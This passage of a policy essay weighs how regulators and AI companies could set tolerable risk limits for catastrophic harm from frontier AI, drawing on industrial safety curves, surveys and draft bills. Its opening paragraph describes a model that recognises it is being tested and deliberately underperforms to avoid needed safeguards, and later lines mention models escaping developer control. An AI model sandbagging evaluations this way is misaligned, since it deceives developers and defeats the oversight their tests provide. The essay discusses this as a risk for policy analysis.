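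Without a risk limit, nobody can say why a capability threshold is set at one level and not another. Capability thresholds also depend on the model doing its best in the test. If a model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, the developer could release it without the safeguards it needed. Raman and colleagues devote one of their three case studies to this kind of deception.

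Another objection is that the same abilities do both good and harm. Suppose a model adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic, but helps scientists develop vaccines so quickly that the chance of a natural one falls by 0.5 points. A limit on harm alone could block this model even though it makes pandemics less likely overall. A regulator could avoid this by also counting reductions in the same kind of harm, though developers would then have to prove the benefit to the same standard as the risk. Deciding whether to count economic benefits is harder, because counting them means trading lives for income.

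Koessler and colleagues also worry that a limit would encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. In the example, a company could escape every safeguard by persuading itself that only one group a year would try. Outside experts could make or check the estimates. Without a limit, though, a company doesn't need to estimate the risk at all, so this is a better argument for independent checks than against the limit.

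### Adding a little risk at a time

Most proposals limit marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes risk added by earlier models, the total can keep growing. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%, and a rule allows each new model to raise the existing risk by a tenth. The first model could raise it to 1.1%, the second to 1.21%, the tenth to 2.6% and the 24th to nearly 10%, all within the rule. Medical devices that only have to match their predecessors can get worse in the same way.

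Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Meta, for example, asks in its 2025 framework whether a model can "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gave the same dangerous help as a rival's would not count as unique.

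Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the risk before chatbots existed, would stop this drift. A single company can fairly object that withholding its model does little good if attackers can already use an equally dangerous one, since it can't control what its rivals do. The objection is much weaker for a regulator, who can require safeguards from all companies at once. The exception is a model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall the copies, so the regulator would have to accept the extra risk from that model as permanent and decide how much more to allow.

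### What companies and governments have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies adequately reduced them. Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they intended to identify such thresholds too. But the companies' commitments let them define the thresholds by capabilities or safeguards instead of risk, so a company could keep its promise without stating what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

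Developers of the largest AI models can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the code requires companies to set clear and measurable thresholds for each risk, justify them and add safety margins. Companies still choose the level of each threshold themselves.

The institute compared this measure with the companies' own frameworks from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly described dangerous abilities in words, and Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Elon Musk's company xAI set numerical limits, requiring its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to be dishonest in fewer than half of its answers on a test called MASK.

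These limits apply to error rates rather than risk. If a model answers 1 in 20 dangerous questions at random, someone who asks a question in 20 different ways has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much the answer would help an attacker, and xAI did not tie its limit to any particular attack.

Stelling and colleagues rated twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older industries. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores. The raters work for SaferAI, which also developed the ideal framework behind the criteria, and they assessed only what the companies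 had written.

A company may be more careful than its documents require. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October because, as Reuters reported, it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A company's own standard can therefore stop a valuable product, but outsiders could not have predicted this decision from a published limit, and OpenAI remains free to change the standard. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

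California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The UK Health and Safety Executive's limit for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 does not set an acceptable likelihood.

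The law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that promises only to "consider" pausing can hardly break its promise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Companies know their models best, so the state lets them design the safeguards and checks what they claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

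### Extending the disaster curves

The F–N lines that regulators use for chemical plants do include a frequency, so they offer one way to fill the gap. No regulator has extended them to a global catastrophe, and the following calculation is only an illustration. For an event that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of everyone alive, the British line with its conventional slope of −1 would allow

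0.01 / 800 million ≈ 1 in 80 billion per year

and the steeper Dutch line would allow

0.001 / (800 million)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ per year

Forecasters think the risk from AI is far higher. A survey of experts in May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gives a range of 2% to 12% from expert forecasters. Spread evenly over 75 years, that range compares with the British line as follows:

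| Chance by 2100 | Chance per year | Multiple of the extended British line |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 1 in 3,700 | about 22 million |
| 12% | about 1 in 590 | about 140 million |

Even if the forecasters overestimated the risk by a factor of a million, it would still be above the limit. The choice between the British and Dutch slopes matters a lot for a chemical plant, but here the risk is above the limit with either one.

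A government can't use this calculation to choose a limit. Extending HSE's single point for 50 deaths to 800 million assumes that the same rule holds for accidents 16 million times larger. In the scenario with rapid progress, the median expert also put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, so wars, natural pandemics and other dangers the world already lives with appear to exceed the line by millions of times too.

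No one could show that a model met such a limit, either. Eighty billion years is almost six times the age of the universe. The chance of a mistake in calculating a risk that low would be much larger than the risk itself. A law that applied the limit literally would therefore in effect ban frontier AI.

HSE's limit can be compared with an AI forecast at 50 deaths without extrapolation. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62% chance that an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. That is about 1 in 25 a year, nearly 200 times the frequency HSE calls intolerable. But HSE's limit covers one industrial site, while the forecast covers every AI system in the world and includes purely financial disasters, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular model's risk is intolerable.

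The answer is less clear under HSE's limits on individual risk. A 2% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills exactly one person in ten would give each of us a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 37,000, which is within HSE's tolerable region. At a 12% chance, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 5,900, above the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. The case for a special limit on frontier AI therefore depends partly on the view that 800 million deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over many years and places, because a society may not recover from losing a tenth of its people.

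### What Australians would accept

Another way to choose a limit is to ask people. Noetel reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. According to Noetel, flying carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year, and AI is at least 4,000 times riskier.

The ratio of AI's expected death toll to aviation's depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill. A 2% chance of 800 million deaths by 2100 is 16 million deaths on average, or about 210,000 a year, which is 1,400 times aviation's toll. It is also unclear what an aviation standard would mean for AI, because people can avoid the risk of a flight by not flying, but they cannot opt out of a global catastrophe.

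Respondents also answered questions that specified what they would give up for safety, and these are more useful for setting a limit. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

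A 1% limit on the risk of catastrophe would be too loose for about half of the respondents. If the other half would accept that risk in return for AI's benefits, more than 40% of the sample must have asked for AI to be as safe as airlines in one answer and accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe in another. People seem to want very safe AI in general, but to tolerate much more danger when they see what they would get for it. A government that relied on the aviation question alone would choose a far stricter limit than the trade-off question supports.

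### Why a cost-benefit calculation doesn't settle it

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much risk is acceptable. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. Society can switch the AI off at any time and keep the income gained, and must decide how long to leave it on.

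Each extra year brings 10% more income and a 1% chance of losing everything. If being alive is worth V times a year's income, the expected loss is 1% of V. Society should therefore continue as long as

1% × V < 10%, or V < 10

Jones starts with V at about 6, a figure based on the value of a statistical life. As people get richer, V rises, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on one assumption:

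| What doubling someone's income adds to their wellbeing | Years before switching AI off | Chance that everybody dies |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount each time | 40 | 33% |
| Half as much each time | about 4.5 | about 4% |
| A quarter as much each time | about 2.4 | about 2% |

In the first row, people end up 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists have used all three assumptions, and evidence about how people spend money can't settle which one holds for incomes nobody has ever had. Jones also found that if AI helped people live much longer, even those in the bottom two rows would accept a much larger risk. The simple calculation leaves out people who have not been born yet, and counting them would lower the acceptable risk.

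This range is much wider than the gap between British and American values of a statistical life. The cost-of-errors formula can't supply the limit, but it is still useful for comparing safeguards, since a cheap safeguard that removes a large risk is worth having in every row.

### Proposals for a legal limit

A draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would let the US government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

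The word "imminent" matters more here than the 50 deaths. A model with a 1% chance of killing a million people over the next ten years would kill 10,000 on average, but a court might not call that danger imminent. The government could then block a model that was about to injure 51 people but not this one. Safety advocates said the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to change it.

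*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside the companies, make models meet standards that the government sets, and let a regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

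A limit on the speed of improvement has no counterpart in the older industries. Aviation regulators can use past accidents to estimate risk because new aircraft resemble old ones. If each new AI model could do things that no earlier model could, a regulator's estimates would go out of date with every release. Slower improvement would give people more time to test each model before the next arrived, but it would also delay the benefits.

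Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), calls for a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government agencies would define the levels and the safeguards for each, much as the US does for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent federal examiners would work inside the companies. A biologist who works with Ebola follows the rules for the highest level without calculating the chance of an outbreak, and developers could likewise follow a hazard scale without relying on unreliable risk estimates.

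A scale like this is a set of capability thresholds that the government writes instead of the company. Somebody still needs a view about risk to decide which abilities belong at which level. The scale also doesn't limit total risk. If 20 developers each released a model that added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, together they would add about 1 in 500. Concorde's regulators faced a similar problem and divided the total among the possible failures. An AI regulator could divide a total among developers, but would then have to decide whether a new company gets a share and whose share to reduce.

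A few proposals would ban the most dangerous systems instead of limiting their risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published in December 2026, is one of them, and it would also require independent testing of other systems. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) asks governments to require testing of the most advanced models, with limits on autonomous AI research that get stricter as the systems become more capable. A ban makes sense for systems whose risk no safeguard could keep tolerable, but officials still need a test to identify them.

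Governments can also act without a stated limit. In June 2026 the US suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models under its export-control rules. The median expert in the 2026 forecasting survey gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first release of a model on safety grounds by 2030. Without a limit in law, a developer can't know beforehand what would trigger such an order, and the public can't tell whether officials treat companies alike.

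### Who may set the limit

Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than those who could reduce the risk. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which 272 experts gave developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing AI risks, but expected users and the public to bear most of the harm. A company that sets its own limit is deciding how much risk other people bear, like the employer whose software rejects good applicants.

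Campos and colleagues agree with Koessler and colleagues that regulators should set the limit, and add that the process should be democratic. Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe, and 74% were more worried that the government would regulate too little than too much.

Deciding whether a risk is worth taking doesn't require the knowledge of a model needed to estimate that risk. The best argument for letting companies set the limit is that they understand their models better than any official does, but a developer could estimate how much its model helps an attacker, independent testers could check the estimate, and a public body could set the limit. Until a public body does, Campos and colleagues want companies to publish their own limits after consulting the public, because companies' current choice of safeguards implies a limit that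 outsiders can't see.

A national regulator would solve only part of the problem. If the US licensed a model that raised the chance of a global catastrophe, it would accept that risk for about eight billion people, most of whom can't vote in its elections. Microsoft wants governments to recognise each other's tests and prepare together for serious incidents, which would help them share evidence but would not give other countries a say in the limit. India could ban an American model, but that would not protect Indians from a virus that somebody designed with the model elsewhere.
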